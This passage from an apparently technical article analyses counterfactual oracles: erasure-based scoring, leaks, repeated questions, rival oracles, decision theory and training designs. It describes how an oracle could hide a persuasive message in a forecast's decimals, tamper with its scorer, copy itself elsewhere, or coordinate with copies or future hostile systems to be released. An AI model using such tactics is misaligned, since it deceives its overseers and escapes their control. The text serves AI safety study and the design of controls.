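The first term favours 6 and the second favours 10.5, the ordinary oracle's answer. The best compromise is

a = (6 − 4.32λ) / (1 − 0.84λ).

| Share of scored answers that people read | Best answer |
|---|---|
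| 0 | 6 |
| 1% | 6.01 |
| 10% | 6.08 |
| 50% | 6.62 |
| 90% | 8.66 |
| 100% | 10.5 |

Small leaks do little damage here because a forecast far from 6 scores badly whenever it stays hidden. They also do little damage in the version where any forecast below 1 frightens the lenders and ruins the company. In that version, a ruinous forecast scores best only if people read more than about 84% of the scored answers.

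But these results depend on how much the oracle can gain from a leak. Take an answer that scores c less than the honest one when hidden and G more when it leaks. It beats the honest answer if

λ × G > (1 − λ) × c.

A capable oracle could make c tiny. It could forecast 6 followed by a long string of decimals that encode a message, and stay within 0.001 of the honest answer, which would lower its expected score by at most 0.000001. If the message would persuade a reader to overwrite the score with 1,000, including it raises the expected score once λ exceeds about one in a billion. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that such a message exists, so under their assumptions a leak rate that looks negligible may still matter.

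Designers can change both sides of the inequality by limiting the gain from a leak and raising the penalty for departing from the honest forecast. If the machine cannot record a score above zero, and profit has a variance of 4, a leak can gain the oracle at most 7.24 over the honest forecast. If the machine also rounds forecasts to the nearest half, the smallest departure from 6 lowers the expected score by 0.25. A departure can then raise the expected score only if more than about 3% of scored answers leak. Rounding also limits the message a forecast can carry, since there are only 25 possible forecasts between 0 and 12. *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, describes a second design that relies only on this kind of limit. People read all of that oracle's answers, but each answer can carry very little information.

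### The scoring machine

Even without a leak, every hidden answer has one reader, which is the machine that scores it. Let M stand for the state of that machine, including its record of W. The diagram then needs another path:

> A → M → R

Erasure doesn't break this path, because the machine processes an answer for scoring only when E = 1, so both arrows operate in exactly the episodes that earn a reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw a diagram of the general case, in which a physical system computes the reward and the agent can modify that system. The agent then has an incentive to change how its reward is calculated, which researchers sometimes call wireheading.

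In an online discussion of the paper, a critic asked why the automatic scorer should be immune to manipulation, and why anyone should think it measures the intended quantity. One of the authors replied that the argument is valid only under those assumptions. Another critic suggested that the highest-scoring answer might alter the machine so that its record matches the answer. Nobody would notice at the time, because people aren't allowed to look.

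The critics are right that erasure moves part of the problem from human readers to a machine. The problem is easier there, though. A person has to understand an answer to use it, while the scorer only has to subtract one number from another. The designers can also choose an order of events that protects the record:

1. The machine seals the answer without processing it.
2. Once W is settled, a separate system writes its value to a medium that nobody can alter.
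3. Only then does the scorer open the answer, check that it is a number in the permitted range, and calculate the score.

The answer cannot corrupt a record that was complete before anything opened the answer. The remaining risk is a fault in a program short enough to check line by line. This does not protect against a record that was wrong from the start, such as misstated accounts.

It also does not cover what the oracle does while working out its answer. An oracle that copied itself to another computer during that time would have affected the world without using its answer. The node A therefore has to represent everything the machine emits, and the designers have to make sure that the machine emits only the sealed answer.

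Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe a remedy that changes the agent instead of the machine. The agent predicts the outcome of each choice and evaluates the predictions with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function later. An oracle of this kind would rank answers by the current scoring formula, so it would gain nothing by corrupting M. The designers would have to specify what the oracle maximises, which is harder than writing a short scoring program.

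### Asking again after an erasure

When the coin hides an answer, the asker still wants to know it, so the obvious response is to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rorke forbid this until W is settled. The second answer will probably be read, so a forecast could still affect W even though the first answer was hidden.

Suppose the asker may put the question about the company twice, with an erasure rate of 1% each time. If the machine hides the second answer too, nobody reads anything, so the best second answer is 6. The first answer earns a score only if it is hidden, and in that case the asker reads the second one 99% of the time, which lifts profit to 7.8. The best first answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or 7.78. Further repeats raise it again:

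| Times the asker may put the question | Best first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.86 |
| 4 | 9.51 |
| No limit | 10.5 |

People usually read the first answer, so letting them ask again spoils the forecasts even in the 99 cases out of 100 where nobody asks again.

The table applies to an oracle that can tell whether a question is being asked for the first or second time. If it can't, it has to give the same answer both times, and allowing one repeat is nearly as bad as allowing unlimited repeats. An oracle trained to match the outcomes in its scored episodes would settle at about 10.3.

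Repeating a question causes trouble when reading the honest answer changes the outcome. Repeats are harmless if, for example, a company will succeed unless someone forecasts its failure, because the honest answer is then "success" however often people ask.

In a forum post on how oracles generalise from their training, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect operators to ask again in practice, perhaps by rewording a question or splitting it into parts. They see this as one case of a wider problem, since answers to different questions can be logically connected. If the machine hides a forecast of a company's profit but releases one of its dividend, readers can infer much of the hidden forecast.

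A ban on repeating the same words is therefore too narrow. The erasure has to cover the topic and everyone who might ask about it. Suppose a public chatbot erases the answer in each conversation independently, with a probability of 1%. If 1,000 users ask about the same company, the chance that all the answers stay hidden is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, so in practice the oracle would never be scored in a world without its forecasts.

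A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested permitting repeated questions by having the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. The reply was that if a question were asked n times, the oracle would be describing a world in which n answers in a row are erased, which has probability εⁿ. If it is asked three times with a 1% erasure rate, that probability is one in a million, and the asker in that world is likely to be very frustrated and to act accordingly. The reply recommended a lower erasure rate instead. Scoring the oracle only when every repeat is hidden amounts to a lower rate anyway, with more opportunities for a mistake.

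### Two oracles with separate coins

A rival's oracle can undo an erasure in the same way as a repeated question. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, each with its own fair coin, and ask about the same company. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, investors still read the second one's forecast, b. Leaving aside the rare cases in which both are hidden, the best answers are

a = 4.2 + 0.6b and b = 4.2 + 0.6a.

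Both equations hold only if a = b = 10.5. If both forecasts start at 6 and each oracle adjusts to the other, the forecasts move to 7.8, then 8.88, and on towards 10.5. Double erasures lower this limit slightly, to 10.39 at an erasure rate of 1%.

Both oracles pass every check so far. Neither answer influences its own erasure, neither hidden answer leaks, and neither oracle has a control incentive on profit. Each forecast is also correct for a world in which nobody reads that particular forecast, but this is no longer the world without forecasts that the askers had in mind.

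Hudson and Treutlein make the argument in general terms, using the example of OpenAI and DeepMind asking separate oracles about semiconductor prices. If one oracle's forecast would not come true once published, the other can improve on it by predicting the reaction. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only self-fulfilling forecasts are stable, and that the two oracles in effect search for one. With many oracles, hiding any single forecast achieves almost nothing, because people know nearly as much without it.

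The conclusion about stability is slightly too strong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Suppose the hospital consults two counterfactual oracles, and one forecasts 20% while the other forecasts 90%. Each is right whenever it is scored. When the 90% forecast is hidden, the hospital reads 20% and withholds the extra care, so the risk is 90%. When the 20% forecast is hidden, the hospital reads 90% and provides the care, so the risk is 20%. Two oracles can therefore also settle on contradictory forecasts, neither of which would come true if published alone.

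When several forecasts are self-fulfilling, something has to determine which one the oracles reach. In Heitzig's start-up example, announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success makes that the actual chance. The 80% forecast is unstable, so two oracles that adjust to each other would probably move away from it and end at 10% or 90%, depending on where they began. Heitzig worries that any rule for choosing among such answers gives a capable system discretion that it could learn to use for its own ends. A single counterfactual oracle has no such choice, because the world without forecasts has only one expected outcome.

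### Sharing one coin

Participants in online discussions have proposed that all the oracles share one random draw. If a single coin flip determines whether both forecasts are hidden or both are shown, each oracle is scored only when investors have read neither forecast, and both oracles answer 6.

Hiding the two forecasts together only some of the time helps partially. If r is the chance that the other forecast is hidden, given that this one is, the forecasts settle at (4.2 + 1.8r) / (0.4 + 0.6r).

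| Chance that the other forecast is hidden too | Forecast of each oracle |
|---|---|
| 1% (separate coins) | 10.39 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| 90% | 6.19 |
| 100% (one coin) | 6 |

This seems to contradict the rule that erasure must share no cause with the outcome, because the shared coin influences both. It hides the first forecast and also determines whether investors read the second, which affects profit. Conditioning on E₁ = 1 therefore gives a different result from intervening to hide only the first forecast.

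The designers want that difference. The askers want to know what happens when nobody reads either forecast, which is what do(E₁ = 1, E₂ = 1) describes, and the shared coin makes the scored episodes a fair sample of that world. If the state of the economy influences the erasure, the scored episodes over-represent calm periods and the sample is no longer fair. Correlation between the erasures is therefore useful as long as they are not correlated with the background causes of the outcome. In the diagram, the analyst can merge E₁ and E₂ into a single node E with no parents, and the original derivation applies again.

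This would be hard in practice. Competing firms would have to agree on the coin and on which systems it covers. When it lands on erasure, all the forecasts disappear at once, and investors may react to their absence. The oracles would then correctly predict profits in a market where the forecasts have disappeared, and these may differ from profits in a market that never had oracles.

Timing is another problem. If one firm asks in January about the year's profit and another asks in March, a single coin toss in January can decide whether both forecasts are erased, but the second oracle may have the result of the toss before it answers. It is safer to suspend the later questions after an erasure. If investors did read the January forecast, the March oracle has to take that as given. When investors follow the latest forecast, a January forecast of 6 leads to one of 7.8 in March and 8.88 after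 that. The firms would therefore have to accept only one forecast per question.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a way to use several predictors without hiding anything. A decision-maker asks for the chance of success under each action and takes the best one. Suppose two actions have true chances of 50% and 25%. Under a logarithmic score, a single predictor expects −0.69 if it reports honestly. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second and the predictor expects a higher score, −0.56, because the second action's result is easier to predict.

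Hudson takes each predictor's score and subtracts the average score of its rivals. A more predictable outcome then raises everyone's score equally, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the decision. With at least two predictors who know the true chances, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action. These results depend on having a separate forecast for each action. If two predictors competed under this rule with ordinary published forecasts of the company's profit, and investors followed the average, both would still forecast 10.5.

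### Correlations without an arrow

The analysis of the two firms assumed that each oracle treats the other's answer as fixed. If the oracles are copies of the same program, one could instead reason that its copy will give the same answer, even though no arrow connects the two answers.

Whether this matters depends on the oracle's decision theory, its rule for relating choices to expected results. Causal decision theory judges an answer by its effects, so it uses do(a), as the derivation did. Evidential decision theory judges an answer by what one would expect on learning that the oracle gave it, so it conditions on A = a. Functional decision theory reaches similar conclusions about copies by treating the choice as the output of a calculation that all of them perform.

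Causal and evidential oracles can give very different forecasts. Suppose two copies of an oracle have separate coins and an erasure rate of 1%, and the company's lenders panic at any forecast below 1. Apart from the panic, profit has a variance of 4. Two causal oracles can settle at 10.39 each. They can also settle at 0.06 each, because if investors nearly always read the copy's ruinous forecast, ruin is the correct prediction. A causal oracle can't choose the second pair for its higher score, since it controls only its own answer. An evidential oracle compares the pairs directly. Its expected score when hidden is −4.19 if both copies answer about 10.2 and −0.40 if both answer about 0.06, so both copies forecast ruin.

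Using one coin for both would prevent this, because the copy's forecast would never be read when the oracle's own was scored. Both would then do best by answering 6. But the same coin has to be used for every system whose answers the oracle regards as linked to its own, and the oracle has to believe that it is.

#### Earlier oracles that may have been released

A commenter on *Oracle paper* extended the argument to the past. Suppose some answers, if people read them, would lead to the release of an oracle that then frees all later ones. An oracle considering such an answer might reason that earlier oracles in its position probably gave the same answer. Giving it would then be evidence that one of them is already free and will come to the rescue before the episode ends. In symbols, let K be the event that this oracle gives such an answer and K* the event that an earlier one did. The oracle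 is tempted if

(P(K* | K) − P(K*)) × value of rescue > cost of the answer.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, the design is defended on the grounds that rewards are episodic, so an oracle gains nothing from a release after its episode. This answers the simpler worry that an oracle will repeat a dangerous message until somebody reads it, but not the worry here, because the rescue would arrive within the current episode. Causal decision theory resolves this worry, because an intervention on the present answer leaves the past unchanged, so P(K* | do(K)) = P(K*) and the left-hand side is zero. The argument therefore works only if the oracle treats its answer as evidence about the past or is unsure which of several oracles it is. In the second case, even a causal reasoner may choose as if it were deciding for all of them.

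Hudson and Treutlein think this reasoning could cancel the benefit of single-episode rewards. An oracle might give a slightly worse answer now because doing so is evidence that its past and future copies are also making sacrifices that help it. They hope training produces causal oracles by default, but add that a clever oracle that reasons this way would behave identically on the training data. Their preferred oracle would ignore both types of consequence. Bengio and colleagues define a related property for predictors.

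#### Messages from later systems

Another argument from online discussions works even if the oracle reasons causally. Suppose an oracle predicts a price two days ahead and the machine hides the answer. A day later, someone loses control of a powerful new AI system. The system could set the price to match the hidden forecast, or give the oracle its maximum reward directly. It might do so only if the forecast contains a message that would have led readers to build the system sooner. An oracle that expects this will score better when its answer is hidden if it includes the message, and people will read the message in the 99 cases out of 100 where the answer isn't hidden.

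This requires the later system to spend resources for the sake of a world where people read the answer, even though it already knows the answer stayed hidden, which is a demanding assumption. Philosophers call this puzzle counterfactual mugging. You lose a coin toss, and someone asks you to pay because they would have rewarded you had you won, provided you were the sort of person who pays after losing. Causal decision theory recommends refusing. If the later system also refuses, the oracle has no reason to include the message.

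The diagram can show only part of this danger. If the later system reads the stored answer before setting the price, the answer has leaked to a reader the designers didn't foresee, and the diagram can show this as a causal path, A → later system → W. But if the system works out the answer by running a copy of the oracle's program, no arrow from A represents the connection.

Using several oracles could make the problem worse in two ways. First, if their forecasting periods overlap, each can pass a message to an earlier one, and a system from the distant future could influence the present through the chain. Second, two oracles with separate coins could trade directly. Each would publish a design for an AI that rewards the other, and each would receive its reward when its own answer was hidden and the other's was read. Two causal oracles would not start such a trade. But if one oracle is known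 to be committed to publishing its design, cooperating may be a causal partner's best response, because the resulting AI will reward it. A shared coin would prevent the trade, because one answer would never be hidden while the other was read.

One proposed reply is to build an oracle that first assumes every similar system will give some fixed default answer, such as a blank, and then chooses its own answer by causal reasoning. Two copies of it would each expect the other to publish nothing useful, and both would forecast 6 for the company. But this assumption about the other oracles is deliberately false, so the forecasts will be wrong wherever those oracles influence events. The designers would also have to give the system this unusual decision theory and ensure that it keeps it.

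Other replies restrict how people use oracles. Forecasts that reach only minutes ahead give a hostile system little time to take control and reward anyone. If no forecasting period crosses some agreed date, no chain of messages can cross it either. The most practical suggestion is for everyone to stop using oracles for N days whenever an answer from an oracle with an N-day forecasting period is erased. The world in which the answer is hidden then contains no later oracle to relay a message, and the pause also prevents repeated questions and new forecasts from rivals.

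The pause is less disruptive when forecasts are short and erasures are rare. With one question a day, a 30-day period and an erasure rate of 1%, users would get about 100 days of answers between pauses and lose 23% of all days. At a rate of 0.1% they would lose about 3%, and they could insure against the interruption. The pause stops the chain, but a hostile system that honours such bargains could still reward the hidden answer if it would arise within the N days without any help from oracles. The messages could then make that system arise sooner, though they could not create one that would never have existed.

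## Choosing between a real coin and an imagined erasure

A physical coin toss gives the oracle real examples of what happens when nobody reads its answer, but only if designers isolate the coin from the answer, the economy, the staff and rival oracles. Each erasure also leaves somebody without an answer. Several designs avoid both problems by erasing the answer only in a model of the world and using the model's prediction of what would follow.

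Inside a model, the designer can set E = 1 by intervention, which removes every arrow into E, so not even a nervous manager can influence it. But the answer is then only as good as the model. With a real coin, some answers are hidden, and the designer eventually sees the outcomes for some of them. If the erasure is only imagined, people read every answer, so the designer never observes what happens when an answer goes unread and can't use that outcome to find out that the model was wrong.

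### An oracle that plans for a blank screen

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, by Koen Holtman, develops such a design in detail. The oracle's only action is to show a text on a screen. Holtman describes it with two diagrams, one of a learning world, where the oracle gathers experience, and one of a planning world, where it works out what to say.

The learning world represents reality. Its arrows have these meanings:

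| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| State ⇢ answer | The oracle observes the current situation, including the question |
| Record ⇢ answer | Past experience shapes the answer |
| Answer → next state | People read the screen and act on it |
| State → next state | The rest of the world carries on |
| State, answer, next state and old record → new record | The oracle adds to its record what it observed, what it displayed and what followed |

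From the record, a learning system builds a function that predicts the next state from the current state and whatever is on the screen. The planning world then uses this function, but with a different screen. For a question about two time steps ahead, it looks like this:

> state now → next state → final state → R
>
> blank screen → next state
>
> blank screen → final state
>
> state now ⇢ A → R

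The learned function supplies the arrows into the next and final states. The people in this world see a blank screen at every step, whatever the oracle answers. The answer, A, has a single arrow, into the reward, because it is only compared with the final state. Holtman writes the reward as qual(a, ques(s)(s₂)), where ques(s) is the question that people ask in the actual state s about some property of the final state s₂, and qual measures how well the answer a predicts that property. For the company, the property is profit and the measure can be squared error, so the best answer is 6 if the learned function is right. The oracle then displays that answer on the real screen.

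No directed path leads from A to the reward through any state of the world, so the graphical criterion rules out a control incentive, as it does for the twin network. The blank screen takes the place of E = 1 and has no parents because it is a constant.

The design also solves the problem of repeated questions. With a coin, letting people ask a second time raised the best first answer from 6 to 7.78. In the planning world, a second question only produces another blank screen. A rival's oracle is still a problem, and Holtman notes that answers become harder to interpret if people facing a blank screen routinely consult another oracle. But if the model represents the rival's screen separately, the designers could blank that screen too, without the agreement between firms that a shared coin would need.

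Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which has the reward function, from the real machine, which just carries out the resulting policy. Holtman uses this distinction to answer a worry about agents with stop buttons. It also answers the similar worry that a sufficiently clever oracle would notice the real world and start maximising its accuracy there, as long as the machine really is running this procedure and training has not given it some other goal.

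### What published forecasts cannot teach the model

The oracle's record contains no blank screens, because people saw every answer. Holtman acknowledges this, and the company example shows how serious it can be. In the formula for published forecasts, 4.2 + 0.6a, the 4.2 is 70% of the company's unread profit of 6, but published episodes reveal only the 4.2. Three models therefore fit them equally well:

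| Share of unread profit that the company keeps | Unread profit | Profit after a published forecast of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| 70% | 6 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 10.2 |

The models make the same predictions for every published forecast, so more published forecasts won't help to choose between them. The planning oracle would answer 4.2, 6 or 8.4, depending on which model the learning system happened to select. One hidden episode would be enough to show which model is right, since profit in this example doesn't vary by chance.

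Holtman mentions two remedies. One is to actually erase some answers at random, which would work but requires the coin again. The other is to learn from times when people asked about something else, because investors learn no more about the company's profit from an answer about rainfall than from a blank screen.

This second source of data takes no extra effort to collect, but people don't choose their questions at random. Suppose the company earns 2 in weak years and 10 in strong ones, which are equally common, and people ask about it in 75% of weak years and 25% of strong years. Profit then averages 8 in the years when nobody asks, and would average 4 without a forecast in the years when people do. A model that can't distinguish weak years from strong ones would answer 8 when the right answer is 4. The designer removed every shared cause from the planning world, but the data reintroduces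 one, because the kind of year affects both the profit and whether people ask. As with the bank's index of market stress, the bias disappears if the model sees whatever led people to ask.

Training only on unread episodes leaves the opposite problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that if no prediction in the training data ever affected an outcome, it is unclear how the oracle will treat its own influence later. After years without forecasts, two systems would have identical training records even if one keeps answering 6 when people start reading and the other switches to 10.5.

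### Predicting as if an erasure had happened

Armstrong's design also has a version that needs no reward. It uses a sequence predictor, which receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. A coin flip occasionally causes a prediction to be erased, and the machine then adds a special mark, e, to the history. The predictor's task is always to give the best prediction for the history followed by e, even when no erasure is coming. This version therefore uses both a real coin and an imagined erasure.

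A reward-based oracle must have no information about whether an erasure is coming, but a flag marking erasure is harmless for the sequence predictor because it is on whenever the predictor answers. The simple forecaster, whose flag was 1 for hidden answers, predicted 6 with the flag on and 3 with it off. If the machine always turns the flag on before asking for a prediction, people read the 6.

Running the predictor with and without the mark also gives a rough measure of how much a forecast could change the outcome it predicts. For the company, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

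But adding e is conditioning, not intervening, so e counts as evidence. At the bank whose staff hid more answers in calm periods, a predictor given e correctly infers that times are probably calm, and forecasts a default rate of 7% instead of 12%. The coin must therefore still be independent of the economy. After an erasure, the outcome must also not depend on the erased prediction, a condition that fails if predictions leak. And if no erasure has ever happened, the history has no examples of e, so any prediction after e fits the data equally well.

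The same idea extends to systems that act in the world. Let b be a route of influence that the designers want the system to ignore, and â a default action, such as staying silent. The system chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(b = β | â) × 𝔼[score | b = β, a],

where the sum runs over the possible values β. It evaluates its own action, but weights the values of b as if it had taken the default action. For the oracle, b is whether people read the answer. The formula requires every value of b that is possible after the default to be possible after the other actions too. Otherwise some of the expected scores have no definition.

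### Putting the deletion in the question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only estimates the probability of an event Y given conditions X. It averages over causal theories, weighting each by how well it explains a fixed set of data. Because the data are fixed, the system cannot improve its training score by changing the world. Its designers still share Heitzig's worry about a system that can choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts. Adding "the output is immediately deleted" to the conditions is meant to leave only one correct answer.

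If the system treats the deletion in that clause as an observation, it may infer a cause for it. For example, if firms delete forecasts mostly when their lawyers are worried, a deletion suggests that the company is in trouble. If the system treats the deletion as an intervention, its beliefs about earlier events don't change.

The clause can also contradict what the system knows. A conditional probability is a ratio:

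P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

If the system is certain that people will read its output, both parts of the ratio are zero and every answer is equally valid. A very small probability of deletion is nearly as bad, because a tiny error can change the answer a lot. Suppose the probability of a deletion is one in a million, and the probability of a deletion followed by a profit is 0.6 in a million. The right answer is 60%, but overestimating the second probability by 0.3 in a million makes it 90%.

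The paper suggests a guardrail that rejects questions with impossible or very improbable premises. This is generally sensible, but if people read every output, the guardrail would tend to reject the premise that an output is deleted.

An intervention avoids the division because the model replaces the mechanism that determines whether people see the output, no matter how unlikely that change was. But the model must still predict what happens when nobody reads a forecast, and data without any erasures don't determine that, as the company's three models showed. A real erasure rate of 1% would help with both difficulties, because erasures would then be possible and the data would include examples of them.

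### Training that ignores consequences

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, use a different counterfactual. During training, they ask the system, for many values of q, how probable an event would be if it output q, even if it would really answer something else. For the company's expected profit, the right reply would be 4.2 + 0.6q. The question fixes the output, so the system can't gain by choosing it. They say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

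Bengio and colleagues formalise the approach by distinguishing the system's estimate from the answer that the surrounding software releases. Training questions set the released answer by intervention, and its consequences send no signal back to the estimate. The intervention may change the system's beliefs about the future but not about the past. This restriction matters because a forecast is normally evidence of what the forecaster knew. Someone who sees a published forecast of 10.5 may infer that the forecaster had good news about the company, but that inference would be a mistake if an experimenter had set the forecast to 10.5.

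The released answer can be "no prediction", and setting it to that value amounts to an imagined erasure. The design already uses such an erasure when a guardrail decides whether to release an answer, by comparing the odds of harm with the odds if the system released "no prediction" instead.

#### Keeping consequences out of training

The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward or select a system because of what its released answers bring about. Suppose developers try two versions of a forecaster on companies with nervous lenders and a profit variance of 4, as in the earlier example, and keep the version with the smaller error. The version that publishes 6 has an average squared error of 7.24, while the version that publishes 0 ruins its company and has no error. The developers therefore keep the destructive version, even though neither version gained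 anything by its choice of answer. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid this kind of selection. Observed outcomes may enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

They also give a mathematical definition, based on whether a system treats equivalent futures alike. In their example, a point moves one step left or right at a time. If a predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could steer the point to position 5 with perfectly calibrated forecasts, by publishing 75% whenever the point is left of 5 and 25% whenever it is right of 5.

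Nothing in this world distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it forecasts a 75% chance of moving right at position 3, it must forecast a 75% chance of moving left at −3, which pushes the point away from 5. The predictor therefore can't bring the point to 5 from both sides. It could still steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and concede that the training requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

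They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. That would teach the system about the effects of forecasts in general, but not what a particular company earns when nobody forecasts its profit.

| Design | What takes the place of E | Where it can conflict with what the system knows |
|---|---|---|
| Real coin | A physical draw | Nowhere, if every question has some chance of erasure |
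| Sequence predictor | The mark e, with a coin behind it | The history contains no erasures |
| Holtman's planning oracle | A screen that is always blank | The record contains no blank screens |
| Scientist AI with a deletion clause | A condition in the question | The system is certain that people will read its output |
| Scientist AI with interventions | The released answer, set to a chosen value | The data show no reaction to that value, or to silence |

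### When people want the unread forecast

Heitzig's objection that the forecast describes a world its readers are not in would apply even with a perfect coin or a perfect model. The readers expect to see the reply, so the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false from the moment they ask.

That is a good reason to doubt that the forecast is relevant, but it doesn't make the forecast meaningless. A doctor about to treat a patient can sensibly ask what would happen without treatment. Whether the objection matters depends on how the asker plans to use the answer.

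Suppose engineers ask how likely a bridge is to fail, and they will repair it if the published risk is 5% or more. The risk is 30% without repairs and 1% with them. A forecast that assumes no one will read it is therefore 30%. The engineers need this figure to decide whether to repair the bridge, even though it will no longer apply once they do.

A forecast that had to remain correct after publication would be much less useful here. No such forecast exists for the bridge, since any forecast of 5% or more leads to a risk of 1%, and any lower one leaves the risk at 30%. In such cases Bengio and colleagues allow the software to release the forecast closest to the resulting risk. For the bridge that is 5%, which is four points too high and doesn't show how dangerous the bridge is without repairs.

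A real coin would sometimes hide the warning and leave the bridge unrepaired. Imagined erasures are therefore most attractive for warnings, if the designers can test the model on similar questions where hiding the answer does no harm.

Now suppose the company must publish an official profit forecast, which auditors will later compare with its accounts. The unread forecast of 6 would be wrong by 1.8, and only 10.5 would come true. The lack of hidden episodes doesn't matter here either, because published forecasts reveal the formula 4.2 + 0.6a. But more than one forecast may come true. If the lenders panic at low forecasts, a forecast of 0 would also come true, ruining the company, and something would have to choose between 0 and 10.5. When readers barely react, as in the version where the right published forecast was 6.06, it hardly matters which question people ask.

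### Reporting a range instead

Heitzig wants answers that remain true after people read them, without letting the oracle choose among them. The proposed oracle reports a set of values. It isn't enough for the outcome to fall somewhere in the set, because "anything from 0% to 100%" would always pass. Readers may also narrow the set down and act on part of it. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers adopted some part of it, including no part at all. In symbols, if f(C) is the outcome after readers adopt the set C, the answer must satisfy

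C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports it. The search for this set starts with the outcome when there is no answer, adds the outcome of announcing that value, and continues with every combination of the values found so far. For the company, the values again rise from 6 towards 10.5, and an oracle restricted to intervals reports that whole range. For the bridge, the set is just 1% and 30%, assuming that the engineers would also repair it after reading both figures. This answer is correct and fairly informative, though it doesn't show which figure goes with repairs.

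The start-up with self-fulfilling forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% shows the limits of the method. Its chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%, and excludes the 80% and 90% forecasts. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, which gives a range of 10% to 90%. The designers choose between the two versions, which is safer than letting the oracle choose, but a range of 10% to 90% gives a founder little information.

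The method also depends on the unread forecast it was meant to replace, because the calculation starts there. Heitzig proves that, under certain conditions, including that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, the interval runs from the unread forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated asking would reach. If these conditions held for the start-up, an unread forecast of 79% would give an interval from 10% to 79%, and one of 81% would give 81% to 90%. An error of two points could therefore turn a pessimistic answer into an optimistic one. Heitzig also lists as an open question how to estimate reactions to answers that the oracle never gives, since we can only observe what happens after the answer it did give. A real erasure can at least provide the outcome needed to estimate the starting value.

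## Training on hidden answers and auditing the coin

When an answer is actually erased, designers can observe what happens when nobody reads it, and a learning system can train on that outcome. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai points out that this makes the oracle a fairly ordinary case of supervised learning. The learning is online, meaning it continues while people use the system, and an erasure selects an episode for training.

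The training loop runs as follows:

1. Someone asks a question. The network computes an answer, and the machine seals it.
2. A random device sets E.
3. If E = 0, the machine releases the answer, and the episode plays no part in training.
4. If E = 1, the answer stays sealed until W is settled, and nobody asks the question again in the meantime.
5. A separate system records W, and the scorer computes S(W, A).
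6. The training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly, in the direction that would have raised the score if W had stayed the same.
7. The adjusted network answers the next question.

Suppose the forecast for the company that earns 6 starts at 0, and each hidden episode closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The forecast reaches 3.9 after ten hidden episodes and 5.94 after 44. At an erasure rate of 1%, 44 hidden episodes take about 4,400 questions.

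Step 3 discards 99% of the data, so engineers will be tempted to change it. Published forecasts have outcomes too, but training on them pulls the forecast towards the self-fulfilling 10.5. A more careful way to use these outcomes is to give the model the published prediction as an extra input, so that it can learn how people react. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls this method prediction conditioning and warns that the results depend heavily on the rule for choosing what to publish. In a medical setting, a rule that maximises accuracy may lead to too much care or too little, and for the company the same rule would choose 10.5.

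Training during use avoids some problems with old records, though old records are cheaper. Christiano writes on Arbital that a fixed training set goes out of date and may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. Training on a random sample of the questions people are currently asking reduces both problems. Hudson and Treutlein add that historical data contain no forecasts by the oracle, whereas an erased forecast is one that would normally have influenced events. Training on erased forecasts therefore teaches the network to predict as though its answer will stay hidden, even when that is unlikely. They also note that the procedure is slow and expensive.

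Even a random sample can miss rare errors. If 100 hidden answers contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The feedback also arrives late, so a network that forecasts profits a year ahead learns nothing from today's erasures until next year. Wei Dai warns that an oracle might perform very badly while it adjusts to a changed world.

### The 26-company experiment

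Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way on the invented companies that the running example is taken from. In their 2018 account, company number i earns 26 − i when nobody sees a forecast, so profits run from 25 down to 0. The network has 26 inputs, set to 1 for the company in question and 0 for the others, and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It outputs a profit forecast. Published forecasts change profits by the same rule as in the running example.

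In the experiment, the mean squared error on hidden answers falls to zero as the number of erased episodes grows. The error on answers that people read also levels off, but well above zero.

The reaction rule determines where the second curve should end up. Once the network forecasts each company's unread profit μ correctly, publication raises the actual profit to 0.7μ + 0.6μ = 1.3μ. The forecast is then too low by 0.3μ, and the mean squared error over the 26 companies is

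0.09 × (0² + 1² + … + 25²) / 26 = 0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1.

The forecast for the most profitable company misses by 7.5, while the forecast for the company that earns nothing is exactly right. More training won't reduce these errors, because the network is already giving the answers it was trained to give.

A network that had learned to make self-fulfilling forecasts would show the opposite pattern. It would forecast 1.75μ for each company, with no error on published answers and a mean squared error of about 119.5 on hidden ones. Users see only the published answers, so they would rate this network as perfect and the counterfactual oracle as mediocre. A team that chose between them by published accuracy would wrongly pick the self-fulfilling network.

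The experiment confirms that the training loop finds the right answer in a simple case. It does not test safety, since a network that receives only a company's number cannot plan to manipulate anyone.

### How many answers to hide

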